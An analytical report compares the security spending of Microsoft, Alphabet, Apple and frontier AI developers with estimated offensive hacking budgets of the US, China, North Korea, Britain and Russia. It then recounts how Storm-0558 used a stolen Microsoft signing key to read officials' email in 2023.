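# Security spending of large technology firms compared with state offensive hacking budgets

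## What the published figures count and what they leave out

A technology company's security spending is the money and staff time it puts into keeping intruders out of computer systems. A state's offensive budget is the money it spends on breaking into others' systems, not on protecting its own. Governments spy on and steal from the companies that run much of the world's email, phones, cloud computing and artificial intelligence, so comparing the two is one way to assess whether a private company can keep out a government that has decided to get in. The comparison is difficult because neither side publishes exactly the figures needed.

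### Attackers, defenders and what there is to steal

The defenders here are Microsoft, Google, Apple and three frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable AI models): Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google and Google DeepMind both belong to Alphabet, whose published accounts cover both. The state attackers are government agencies, or groups working for them, that break into computer systems to spy, steal or disrupt. They include the US National Security Agency, the intelligence services of China and Russia, and their contractors.

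Attackers often target a technology firm mainly to reach its customers. A foreign ministry's email may sit on Microsoft's servers, and a dissident's messages on an Apple phone. But firms also hold things of their own that are worth stealing. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft describes source code, the human-readable text of its programs, as critical to its business. It warns that a leak would add to its other security risks, presumably because an intruder who can read a program finds its flaws faster. Alphabet lists similar concerns in its report for 2025: theft of intellectual property, attempts to compromise its infrastructure, flaws in its own products, and weaknesses in software it takes from others.

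A zero-day is a flaw that a product's maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix. An attacker who holds one can get into even a fully updated system. Each use risks exposing the flaw, because a victim who notices the attack may report it, and the flaw loses most of its value to the attacker once the maker fixes it. States therefore stockpile zero-days and use them with some care, while makers pay people to find the same flaws first.

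AI developers also have to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A developer may spend a fortune on computing power to produce them, but they are stored as files, and a thief who copies the files avoids that expense. The developer permanently loses control of the stolen copy, including any limits it had placed on the model's use. Sometimes more than one company has to guard the same model. Microsoft holds rights to use OpenAI's models in its own products, so a thief who wants them may be able to choose which of the two firms to attack.

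### Three kinds of security spending

A company's announced security spending can cover three different activities. Self-defence spending protects the firm's own systems and secrets, such as staff accounts, internal networks, source code and model weights. Product security makes the things the firm sells harder to break into, for instance by having engineers look for flaws in a phone's operating system before it ships. Some firms also build security products for sale, such as software that monitors a customer's network for intruders, and this business normally earns more than it costs.

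In an invented example, a firm announces that it spends $2 billion a year on security. Of this, $1.2 billion goes on developing security software for customers, $500 million on hardening its other products, and $300 million on guarding its own systems. The announced total is more than three times the budget of a state that spends $600 million on offensive hacking. But only the $300 million is relevant to whether the state can steal the firm's source code, and by that measure the state outspends the firm by two to one. Revenue from selling security products is even more misleading, because it measures customers' spending and has no fixed relation to the firm's own.

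The right spending figure to use depends on the attack. A state that wants to read the messages on a particular phone does not need to enter Apple's offices, but it does have to get past the security Apple built into the phone, so the relevant figure is what Apple spends on securing the phone. For the theft of model weights, the relevant figure is what the company spends on protecting itself.

The categories also overlap. An engineer who strengthens the login system of a cloud service protects the firm's customers and, if the firm runs its own business on the same cloud, the firm as well. Microsoft reports that it defends itself with its own security products alongside other companies', so part of what it spends on developing products for sale also protects Microsoft. A strict count of self-defence would leave that part out and come out somewhat too low. This error is probably much smaller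 than the one in the example, where mixing the categories multiplied the answer by nearly seven.

### Why firms publish so little

A company with shares on a US stock exchange must file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2023 the SEC added a cybersecurity section, Item 1C, which requires a company to describe how it identifies and manages serious risks from cyber threats, how its board oversees them, and which managers are responsible. The company must also state whether such risks have materially affected its business, meaning enough to matter to a reasonable investor. The SEC does not require it to disclose its security budget or headcount.

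The three large firms do not volunteer a figure for their security spending. Microsoft's Item 1C, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, gives no spending amount or team size for the year to June 2026. It describes mandatory staff training, fake phishing emails sent to test employees, "red teams" that play the part of intruders, bounties for outside researchers who report flaws, and board reviews at least quarterly.

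Alphabet's Item 1C for 2025 gives no amount either. It mentions teams of "dedicated privacy, safety, and security professionals" under a single vice president, so even a published headcount would mix security staff with privacy and safety staff. Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), for the year to September 2025, describes a dedicated Information Security team and a separate team for risks from suppliers, but gives no size or cost for either. Going by the description, the Information Security team protects the company's own information, and the engineers who harden the iPhone presumably work elsewhere. Microsoft's description covers its internal resources, cloud and products together. So even if all three companies published a number, they would probably not be counting the same thing.

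The law mainly concerns how companies protect themselves. *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, defines an incident as an unauthorised event on, or conducted through, the company's own information systems. On a plain reading, a state that breaks into a customer's iPhone without touching Apple's systems has not caused an incident at Apple.

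US accounting rules require companies to report a total for research spending, but not for security spending. Apple spent $45.77 billion on research in the financial year that ended in September 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's annual R&D spending surges 32% to record $45.77 billion* (2026). Some of that money must pay for security work, but other security costs fall under running data centres and general administration, and the accounts don't add them together. Security would come to about $230 million at half a percent of the research total and about $2.3 billion at five percent, and the research figure doesn't show which is nearer. Even a large sum would not stand out in the accounts. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $479 billion for the same year, so a security programme costing $1 billion would take about a fifth of one percent of it.

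Company statements about material harm also leave out most of the damage from espionage, because they cover only financial loss. Microsoft says in its filing that it does not believe cyber risks have materially affected its results or finances. That can be true of a company from which a foreign government has stolen officials' email, because the theft may cost shareholders very little.

Even less is published about security spending by AI developers. Privately held companies don't file a 10-K. Alphabet's filing covers Google DeepMind, but it reports the central cost of developing frontier models under "Alphabet-level activities" and doesn't separately list spending on protecting them.

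The remaining figures are those that companies choose to release in press statements, pledges and progress reports. Firms have a reason to withhold them, since attackers read them too, and a reason to publish them when customers or governments need reassurance, such as after a serious intrusion. Firms are therefore likely to publish large totals based on the broadest definition of security they can justify. Unless the firm has said what a total includes, it is best read as a ceiling on what the firm spends to defend itself.

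### Why state figures are partial

States have stronger reasons for secrecy, and most publish nothing about offensive hacking. The United States is the main exception, but its published budget can leave out important details. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) explains that the Pentagon's cyber totals include classified programmes, but the details of what the money buys may be in a classified annex that Congress can see and the public cannot.

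The Pentagon requested $5.4 billion for "cyberspace operations" in the 2026 financial year. This covers offensive and defensive operations, training, the development of new capabilities, and "hunt forward" missions, in which American teams look for intruders on the networks of partner countries. The public documents do not give the offensive share, so the total cannot be treated as the American hacking budget. A share between a quarter and three quarters would put offensive spending between $1.35 billion and $4.05 billion.

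That error makes the offensive budget look too big, but others make it look too small. The intelligence agencies do a good deal of hacking, and much of their money comes through the intelligence budget, for which the US government publishes little beyond totals. A budget request is also only what a department asks for, and Congress may grant more or less. The firms' figures are probably too high, but it is unclear whether the state's are too high or too low, so the errors may not cancel.

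### From headcounts to dollars

Companies and governments sometimes give a number of people when they will not give a sum of money. To turn one into the other, multiply three factors:

*cost = headcount × share of the year worked × full cost per person*

The first two factors together give engineer-years. An engineer-year is one engineer working full time for a year, or two for six months each. Full cost is everything the employer pays for an engineer: salary, shares, insurance, pension, desk and equipment.

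If a firm puts 1,000 engineers on a security project for half a year, at a full cost of $300,000 per engineer per year, the project takes 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 engineer-years and costs 500 × $300,000 = $150 million. These numbers are again invented, and in a real calculation the estimate of each factor would add its own error.

A firm's security headcount depends on whether it includes contractors and programmers who fix security flaws among other duties. Microsoft states in its annual report that it expects all its employees to support its security efforts, so a count of everyone with some responsibility for security would include its entire workforce.

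The share of the year each person spent on security is usually the least certain factor in the estimate, because firms seldom publish it. Someone who "worked on security" may have done so full-time all year or for only two weeks. Some headcounts, such as the 34,000 engineers Microsoft counts in its Secure Future Initiative, are already full-time equivalents, so reducing them for part-time work would make the same correction twice.

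The full cost per person varies with the employer and the country. A senior engineer at an American AI developer, paid partly in shares, may cost several times as much as a military hacker, and the difference in pay need not reflect a difference in skill. Comparing budgets in dollars therefore overstates the relative capacity of whichever side pays more. Engineer-years are often the better unit when the two sides hire in different labour markets, but they leave out non-labour costs, including zero-days bought from brokers and the computers that an operation runs on.

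The factors are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If the true headcount in the example is between 800 and 1,200, the share between a quarter and three quarters, and the full cost between $200,000 and $400,000, the total could be anywhere from $40 million to $360 million. The $150 million estimate therefore sits within a ninefold range, though none of the three ranges is unreasonably wide. Estimates of this kind can support a claim that one side spends ten or twenty times as much as the other, but not a claim that it spends 50% more.

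### Four quantities to compare

Even with perfect figures, the choice of what to compare can reverse the answer. For example, a state might spend $1 billion a year on offensive hacking, with 5,000 staff and 400 targets, while a firm spends $300 million a year defending itself, which pays for 1,000 engineer-years. The state has more money and staff in total, but its average of $2.5 million and 12.5 staff per target is far less than the firm devotes to its own defence.

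The state leads by a little over three to one in total budget. Its lead in headcount is larger, at five to one, because it pays its people less. Total budget indicates which side could keep up the contest longer, while headcount indicates which side has more skilled labour, provided that their staff are about equally able.

Comparing spending per target reverses the result. The state's $1 billion, divided among 400 targets, comes to $2.5 million each, and the firm's $300 million is 120 times that. This is perhaps the fairest comparison for an ordinary year, when the firm is one of many targets. But states do not spend evenly, and a company that holds something no one else has can expect a state to spend far more than the average on attacking it.

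For that company, the relevant figure is the cost of one operation. If the state spends $200 million on a single attempt to steal the firm's most valuable secret, and the firm spends $5 million a year protecting that secret in particular, the state outspends the firm 40 to one. The $5 million is too low, because the intruder must also get past the login systems and monitoring that protect everything else, so some of the firm's remaining $295 million should also be counted. How much depends on the design of the firm's systems and can't be determined from budgets.

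The state's $200 million needs the same scrutiny, because it may include staff, tools and infrastructure that the state would have paid for anyway. The marginal cost, meaning what one more operation costs a state that already has these, can be far lower. The research organisation RAND allows up to $1 billion for a single operation in OC5, its top category of attack. A firm's annual security total is not directly comparable, because it has to cover every system against every attacker for a year, while the operation has one target and may take several years.

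## What states spend on offensive hacking

The American figures are the most detailed because the Pentagon has to ask Congress for money in public. They also give some sense of how far off the estimates for other states may be.

### The American request for 2027

The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, asked Congress for $20.5 billion for "cyberspace activities" in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* divides the money into three categories: cybersecurity, cyberspace operations and research. Cybersecurity pays for protecting the Pentagon's own networks, weapons and suppliers, with measures such as encryption equipment and constant monitoring. Cyberspace operations funds military units that work on other people's networks as well as the Pentagon's own. The table compares the request with the one for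 fiscal 2026, using figures from the Congressional Research Service.

| Heading | 2026 request | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $9.1 billion | $12.1 billion | +33% |
| Cyberspace operations | $5.4 billion | $7.7 billion | +43% |
| Cyber Command's part of operations | $2.6 billion | $4.1 billion | +58% |
| Research | $612 million | $633 million | +3% |
| All cyberspace activities | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion | +36% |

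Nearly 60% of the $20.5 billion American total for 2027 is for cybersecurity, which is defensive, so the total overstates the country's hacking budget. Offensive hacking is funded from the $7.7 billion for operations. Of that, $4.1 billion goes to Cyber Command, the military headquarters for hacking and network defence, and $3.6 billion to the armed services, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies.

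The operations heading is growing faster than the rest, but the number of hackers need not grow with it. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the plan was to deepen the skills of existing staff rather than simply enlarge the force, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Some of the new money is for software, including artificial intelligence. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that the request for artificial intelligence rose from $5 million to $138 million in a year.

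A second count of the same 2027 request is little more than half as large. MeriTalk used the first budget tables, before the Pentagon had released the details, and found $11.3 billion for cyber activities and $2.1 billion for Cyber Command. The $11.3 billion combines the accounts of Cyber Command, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force with $4.5 billion for defence-wide work.

Two differences probably explain most of the gap. The Pentagon's cyber total normally includes classified programmes, which the public tables may leave out. The $2.1 billion also covers only the discretionary money that Cyber Command requests in its own name. Rudd (2026), the head of Cyber Command, told the Senate in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that Congress had entrusted the command with nearly $4 billion of the department's budget. The rest is presumably in other organisations' accounts.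 If so, $4.1 billion is the better measure of what the command can use.

The lower count puts $1.7 billion of Cyber Command's money under research and development, but the Pentagon's research heading for cyber totals only $633 million for the whole department. Most of the command's development work must therefore be budgeted under operations, so a search for the cost of hacking tools has to start there.

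Congress may still change all of these amounts. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request for selected weapon systems in mid-2026, Congress had passed neither the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy, nor the appropriations act, which provides the money. Lawmakers were still working on the authorisation bill in early December.

### Narrowing the total towards offence

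The operations heading covers attack and a good deal of defence, including more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions in 2025, by Rudd's count. Cyber Command also runs and defends the Pentagon's own networks. The 2026 estimate of $1.35 billion to $4.05 billion assumed that offence takes between a quarter and three quarters of the heading. On the same assumption, the 2027 request contains between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion for offence.

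Individual budget lines can narrow the estimate slightly. One line in Cyber Command's research budget, called Cyber Operations Technology Support, includes two projects for "cyber weapons and tools", one of them devoted to hard targets. The projects fund exploits, which use a flaw to break into a system, and implants, which remain there to maintain access. HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support*, a commercial summary of the official data, lists the whole line at $413 million in 2024, $505 million in 2025 and $903 million in the 2026 request.

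These amounts overstate weapons spending because the same budget line also pays for artificial intelligence, data analysis and sensors that detect intruders. The 79% rise in the last year is also partly due to money moving between lines. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024) splits the programme among three lines, totalling $618 million of the $1.17 billion for all of Cyber Command's research. HigherGov tracks only the largest. The hard-targets project was in one of the smaller lines in 2025 and appears in the largest in 2026. Measured against all three lines, the increase is at most about 46%, unless the smaller lines still held money in 2026.

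The US procurement budget, which covers purchases such as missiles and aircraft, contains almost none of the money for cyber weapons. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) shows purchases of cyber weapons and tools of about $1.4 million a year in 2024 and 2025, and none in 2026. The expense probably falls under research instead, because an exploit is software, which costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy.

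The other large cost is people. The 2026 request included $1.3 billion for the Cyber Mission Force, Cyber Command's operational arm. The force was originally designed to have about 6,200 people in 133 teams, of which 68 were "protection" teams that defend networks. The other 65 were available for offence or for supporting it, and their proportional share of the $1.3 billion would be roughly $650 million. The true cost is probably higher, because the armed services normally pay military salaries from their own personnel budgets.

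Cyber Command's visible offensive spending in 2026 comes to about $1.55 billion, combining $650 million for teams with at most $903 million for tools. This is near the bottom of the $1.35 billion to $4.05 billion range. The total excludes the command's headquarters, the servers and network access it uses to launch attacks, and whatever part of the other bodies' $2.8 billion goes on offence. But it includes some sensors and defensive software counted as weapons.

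### What the intelligence agencies add

Most of what the intelligence agencies spend on hacking is in addition to this. The National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and much of the NSA, received $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, but the published total does not show how much of it went on hacking. The defence budget also contains large secret sums. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists $58.7 billion for classified research programmes, up from $37.2 billion the year before, but that presumably includes aircraft, satellites and much else, so it cannot be used to estimate spending on hacking.

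Outsiders have seen the US intelligence budget in detail only once, in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave the Washington Post that year's secret budget request. The request totalled $52.6 billion. The newspaper classed $4.3 billion of it, about 8%, as "cyber operations", which apparently included some defensive work. *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* (Barton Gellman and Ellen Nakashima, 2013) described the largest hacking programme in the budget, GENIE, a $652 million project under which the NSA broke into foreign computers, routers and firewalls and left implants there. The NSA expected to control at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013. It had also set aside $25.1 million to buy software flaws from private sellers.

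Dividing the $652 million by the 231 operations gives $2.8 million, which is a poor estimate of what an American cyberattack costs. The money was for GENIE, an NSA programme, in 2013, whereas the intelligence services as a whole carried out the 231 operations in 2011. Most importantly, the US government defined an offensive operation as one meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or machines, so the count excludes spying, which was a large part of what the implants were for.

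The same budget divided by 85,000 implants comes to about $7,700 per implant. But in 2011, even with a GENIE staff of 1,870, the NSA could make full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines on which it had implants. Dividing the budget by those 8,448 gives about $77,000 per machine. The "cost of a hack" can therefore be $7,700, $77,000 or $2.8 million, depending on what counts as a hack.

None of the three figures is a marginal cost. Using an existing implant may cost very little, while getting into a new and well-defended network may cost many times the average. The NSA also had difficulty using the access it already had, which suggests that, at least in 2011, it was short of people to work through the machines rather than ways into them. Gellman and Nakashima reported that the NSA was bringing in an automated system, TURBINE, to manage many more implants.

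The leaked budget is more useful for its proportions. GENIE took 1.2% of the 2013 total, and all cyber operations took 8%. The same shares of the $76.5 billion for 2024 would be about $950 million and $6.3 billion. If three quarters of the larger figure is for offence and the rest for defence, the intelligence agencies' offensive hacking budget would be roughly $1 billion to $4.7 billion. The shares may have changed a good deal in eleven years, probably upwards, since hacking has become more important to intelligence work.

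Adding the Pentagon's share brings estimated American offensive spending to between $2 billion and $10 billion a year. The low figure combines the lowest estimates for 2026, and the high figure assumes that Congress grants the 2027 request in full. The high figure may also count some NSA money twice, because the agency's funding appears both under the Pentagon's operations heading and in the intelligence budget.

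### China: from a ratio to a headcount

There is no public budget figure for China to break down, and most public discussion starts from a remark about the number of its hackers. In April 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a House appropriations subcommittee that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to one even if all the bureau's cyber agents and analysts worked only on China.

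Wray's 50-to-1 ratio counted only the FBI on the American side, though people often repeat it as if China had 50 hackers for every American one. It left out Cyber Command, the NSA, the CIA and every security engineer at a private company. It also compared mainly offensive staff with investigators, who do a different job. Wray may well have been right, but he had a reason to choose a striking comparison, because he was at the hearing to ask for money, including about $63 million for 192 new cyber posts.

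Wray said there were at least 50 Chinese hackers for each member of the FBI's cyber staff, but he gave neither number, so the ratio alone doesn't give a headcount. A figure of 175,000 Chinese hackers, credited to RAND, matches the ratio exactly if the FBI has 3,500 cyber staff. With 2,000 staff the ratio gives 100,000 hackers, and with 1,000 it gives 50,000. Because Wray said "at least", each of these figures is a minimum.

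Another possible source of the 175,000 figure is the yearbook of the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies. One edition gives the Chinese military's Strategic Support Force a strength of 175,000, and others give 145,000. The force included the military's hackers, but it also ran satellites, electronic jamming and psychological warfare. China split it into separate space, cyberspace and information-support forces in 2024. If the hacker figure came from the yearbook, it counts satellite controllers and radio technicians as hackers and leaves out the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service that runs many of China's best-known hacking campaigns.

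The journalist Gerald Posner reported a similar number well before either, in 2010. He wrote that a classified FBI document credited China with 180,000 "cyberspies", of whom 30,000 were in the military and 150,000 were computer experts in private industry. The breakdown shows that the total is so large because it is a count of people the state could call on. Outsiders cannot tell how many of them break into anything in a given year.

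So 175,000 is best treated as a high estimate of everyone connected with the work. The Russian security company Zecurion gave a low estimate in 2017, putting China's cyber forces at 20,000 people and their budget at $1.5 billion. How Zecurion reached these numbers is unclear, and they are now almost a decade old. The Pentagon's recent statements don't help in choosing between the two estimates. Sutton (2026), in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy*, calls China the most significant cyber challenge to the United States and says it invests heavily in its cyber workforce, but gives no headcount or budget.

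### China: from a headcount to money

Converting the two headcounts into spending requires a cost per person. China's statistics bureau put average pay in software and information technology at about 232,000 yuan ($33,000) in 2023 for workers outside the private sector. Private-sector pay is lower. Social insurance, equipment, offices and a share of the cost of tools might bring the full cost to $50,000 per person, which is an assumption, but probably a reasonable one.

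- Low: 20,000 people × $50,000 = $1 billion a year.
- High: 175,000 people × $50,000 = $8.75 billion a year.

The low result is a third below Zecurion's $1.5 billion, which is reasonably close given how rough both estimates are. The low and high calculations both assume that everyone counted works full time on offence. If only half of the 175,000 people did, the high figure would fall to about $4.4 billion.

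Contractors are hard to include in the headcount because the state pays them by the job. The best evidence comes from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company whose internal files leaked in 2024. In an indictment unsealed in March 2025, American prosecutors alleged that i-Soon charged Chinese security agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sold to at least 43 different bureaus. The company had a little over 100 employees at times and took in tens of millions of dollars between 2016 and 2023. A total of $40 million would be roughly $50,000 per employee per year, in line with the assumption above, but actual revenue could have been half or twice as much.

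An official headcount can understate a state's hacking capacity, because an agency with few hackers of its own can buy the results it wants from contractors. Contractors also make hacking cheaper for the Chinese state than an estimate based on salaries would suggest. The prosecutors say i-Soon sometimes broke into systems on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. In those cases the company bore the cost of failed attempts, and the state paid only for the results it wanted.

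The Chinese state also learns of some exploitable flaws for free. Since September 2021, companies that make or sell network products in China have had to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's reporting system shares flaws with the Ministry of State Security. An intelligence service that gets zero-days this way has less need to buy them, and their value would not appear in any hacking budget.

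An amount of yuan worth $1 billion at market exchange rates buys about twice as much in China as $1 billion does in the United States, averaged over everything people buy. Adjusted for this difference in purchasing power, the range of $1 billion to $8.75 billion becomes $2 billion to $17.5 billion. The difference is larger for skilled labour. An American employer paying $200,000 per person would need $4 billion for 20,000 hackers and $35 billion for 175,000. The adjustment does not apply to what China buys abroad, such as advanced chips or zero-days, because it pays the same international prices as other buyers.

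It is hard to say whether China or the United States spends more, because their ranges at market rates overlap almost completely. China very probably has more people, since even the low estimate of 20,000 is about three times the size of the Cyber Mission Force. That force does not include the NSA's and CIA's hackers, though, so on the low estimate China's true lead in people is less than threefold.

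### North Korea: hacking that pays for itself

North Korea's hacking budget is estimated at $400 million to $800 million a year, but nobody has documented it. Kim Heung-kwang, a former computer science professor who left North Korea in 2004, told the BBC in 2015 that 10% to 20% of the country's military budget went to online operations. If that budget is about $4 billion, his percentages give the same range. Kim had been out of the country for more than a decade by then, and outsiders can only guess at the military budget too.

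The estimate of $400 million to $800 million may be too high. South Korea's defence ministry has put the North's cyber force at about 6,800 people, so the estimate implies spending of about $59,000 to $118,000 per person. That is more than the assumed cost of a hacker in China, even though North Korea pays state employees very little. Stationing hackers abroad, buying foreign equipment and training selected students for years would explain some of this spending, but probably not all. At $15,000 per person, which is again only an assumption, the whole force would cost about $100 million.

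North Korea's income from hacking is much better documented than its spending on it. Sutton, citing the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, says the country's hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and more than $6 billion over the years. Blockchains are public ledgers, so investigators can follow stolen coins even when they cannot recover them. The 2025 total is at least two and a half times the highest figure for the hacking budget. North Korea also gets additional income from the wages of technology workers it places in foreign companies under false identities.

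Hacking brings North Korea foreign currency, whereas for most states it is an expense that competes with other public spending. A budget limit does not mean much for an activity that returns several times its cost. But the $2 billion is not a hacking budget, because launderers take a share and Sutton describes the thefts as a way of funding weapons programmes. The income is also very uneven. About $1.5 billion of the 2025 total came from a single theft in February from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea.

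### Britain and Russia

Britain acknowledges having an offensive force but does not publish an annual budget for it. The National Cyber Force, announced in 2020, combines staff from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. In October 2021 Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, spoke of spending £5 billion on it by 2030. Over nine years, that averages about £560 million a year, or a little over $700 million. Some of the money is for building a headquarters in Lancashire, so the running cost should be lower. According to press reports, the force will eventually have about 3,000 people. At £100,000 each, they would cost £300 million a year, or about $400 million.

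A range of $400 million to $700 million therefore seems reasonable for the force once it is fully staffed. It would be too low for British hacking as a whole, because the force's job is to disrupt and interfere with adversaries, while GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, does much of the hacking for espionage. GCHQ's hacking budget is secret.

Less is known about Russia than about any of the others. Its military intelligence, foreign intelligence and domestic security services all run hacking operations, and none publishes a budget for them. Zecurion estimated in 2017 that Russia spent $300 million a year on hacking and employed about 1,000 people. That is $300,000 per person, well above what Russian pay would explain, so either the money covers far more than salaries or the headcount is too low. A low headcount seems more likely with three services involved. A force of 5,000 at $50,000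 each would cost $250 million, so the total may be roughly right even if the headcount is wrong.

Criminal hackers make Russia's budget an even less reliable guide to its offensive hacking. Rudd says that the Kremlin encourages, or at least tolerates, criminals who indirectly serve the state's purposes. They fund themselves through extortion and theft, so Russia can benefit from their tools and the damage they do without spending anything, although it has less control over them than over its own officers.

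### A range for each state

The table gives a rough annual spending range for each state, at market exchange rates, with a confidence grade. No range is graded high, because none of the five states has an official figure for offensive hacking alone. Medium means the range starts from official totals, low means it depends on a headcount or reported plans, and very low means it is based on little more than a single estimate whose method is unknown.

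| State | Offensive spending per year | Main basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2–10 billion | Pentagon requests, plus shares from the leaked 2013 budget | Medium for the Pentagon, low for the intelligence agencies |
| China | $1–9 billion | 20,000 to 175,000 people at $50,000 each | Low |
| Britain | $0.4–0.7 billion | Announced spending and planned staff of the National Cyber Force only | Low |
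| North Korea | $0.1–0.8 billion | A defector's percentage and a South Korean headcount | Low |
| Russia | $0.1–1 billion | Zecurion's estimate, widened by a factor of about three each way | Very low |

The ranges for American and Chinese spending are too wide to show whether a company could match either state. A firm that spent $3 billion a year on its own defence would outspend the United States if the lowest estimate is right, but would spend less than a third of the American budget if the highest is right. The ranges are more useful for judging single operations. An operation that cost $1 billion, the maximum in RAND's top category, would use between a tenth and a half of a year's American spending. It would cost more than even the highest estimate of North Korea's annual hacking budget, though a state could spread the cost over several years.

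## The Storm-0558 intrusion into Microsoft

In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese state, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading American officials' email on Microsoft's servers. A US government board investigated and published a detailed account, so outsiders know more about this intrusion than about most state hacking. Microsoft had also released some security spending figures in earlier years, which makes it possible to ask whether a shortage of money explains the failure.

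### Spending before the breach

Microsoft reported spending about $1 billion a year on security from at least 2017 to 2020, but its descriptions of what the money covered varied. In January 2017, Microsoft vice president Bharat Shah said the company would keep spending more than $1 billion a year on cybersecurity research and development, excluding acquisitions (Fortune, *Microsoft Will Pour More than $1 Billion Annually Into Cybersecurity*, 2017). In a brochure from about the same time, Microsoft said the $1 billion was spent on security, data protection and risk management. Microsoft (2020) put the yearly operating cost of securing its "digital estate" at about $1 billion, including people, equipment and software development.

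The 2020 figure is probably the closest Microsoft has come to publishing what it spends on defending itself, though it seems to include some work that protects customers. The 2017 research money may have been a separate billion, or it may have been the same spending described loosely. If it was the same, spending hardly rose in almost four years, even though Shah had said it would have to rise as more people used the cloud.

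In August 2021, after its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met President Biden, Microsoft made a much larger promise, to invest $20 billion over five years. The White House (2021) said the money would go toward building security into products from the design stage and delivering "advanced security solutions", that is, security products for sale. Microsoft described the aim as better security for its customers. Some of the money may also have protected Microsoft itself, but the company gave no breakdown.

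The pledge works out at $4 billion a year, which Reuters called a fourfold increase, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft CEO Meets with Biden, Agrees to Quadruple Cybersecurity Spending*. The comparison is doubtful because the 2020 figure was what Microsoft spent on its own defences, while the pledge was largely for products. The five years ended in August 2026, but outsiders cannot check whether Microsoft kept the pledge because its annual report gives no total for security spending.

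Microsoft's security staff grew quickly over the same period, from more than 3,500 in both the brochure and the 2020 post to more than 8,500 in 2022 and more than 10,000 in 2023. Some of the increase may come from a broader definition, since the 2022 count included geopolitical analysts, investigators and data scientists (Microsoft, 2022). Dividing the 2020 figure of $1 billion by 3,500 people gives about $286,000 each, and at that rate 10,000 people would cost $2.9 billion a year. That is nearly three times the highest estimate of Russia's offensive budget and within the ranges for China and the United States, although many of the 10,000 worked on customers' security.

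### What a signing key does

When someone logs in to an email account, the login system checks the password and issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user. The browser sends the token to the mail server with each request, so the user doesn't have to retype the password.

The mail server has to tell real tokens from forged ones, so the login system adds a signature to each token. It calculates the signature from the token's contents and a long secret number called the signing key. The server checks the signature with a matching public number, which can verify signatures but cannot produce them.

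Someone who steals the signing key can create a token in any user's name, sign it and have the server accept it, whereas a stolen password opens only one account. Asking users for a code from their phone does not help, because the server treats the token as proof that the user has already logged in.

Providers rotate their signing keys, which means they replace them regularly and have servers reject anything signed with an old one. A stolen key therefore works only until the next rotation.

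### From an old key to business email

The main account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. The consumer login system was more than 20 years old, and staff rotated its keys by hand at long intervals.

Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed this because it had difficulty strengthening the consumer system. That same year, it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old, and the 2016 key still worked after seven years.

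The key should have opened only consumer mail, because Microsoft used different keys for business accounts. But customers had asked for a single place to look up both kinds of public key, and Microsoft provided one without properly updating the code that programs used to tell the two kinds apart. As a result, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, accepted business tokens signed with a consumer key. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could access essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

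The hackers' first known access was on 15 May 2023, but they may have got in earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days. They got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone (Fortune, 2024). The victims included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and Don Bacon, a congressman in the House Taiwan caucus. The hackers also reached four foreign government bodies and several British organisations.

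There were few victims because the hackers were selective. Microsoft believes they weighed the value of each mailbox against the risk of detection, and the Board adds that they seem to have put urgent intelligence first. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to visit Beijing, and several of the State Department accounts belonged to people preparing the trip. Once the hackers had the key, opening one more mailbox probably cost almost nothing.

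### How the State Department noticed

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff saw unusual access to its mail on 15 June, and the next day an alert they had written, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert checked a log that records each time a program opens items in a mailbox, and flagged any program that did not fit the pattern staff had defined as normal. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent, but staff investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June.

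Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had used stolen passwords or infected devices. By the Board's timeline, Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June and was confident by 27 June that the hackers had been forging tokens. The hackers almost immediately began sending phishing emails to the same victims, which suggests that they had lost their access.

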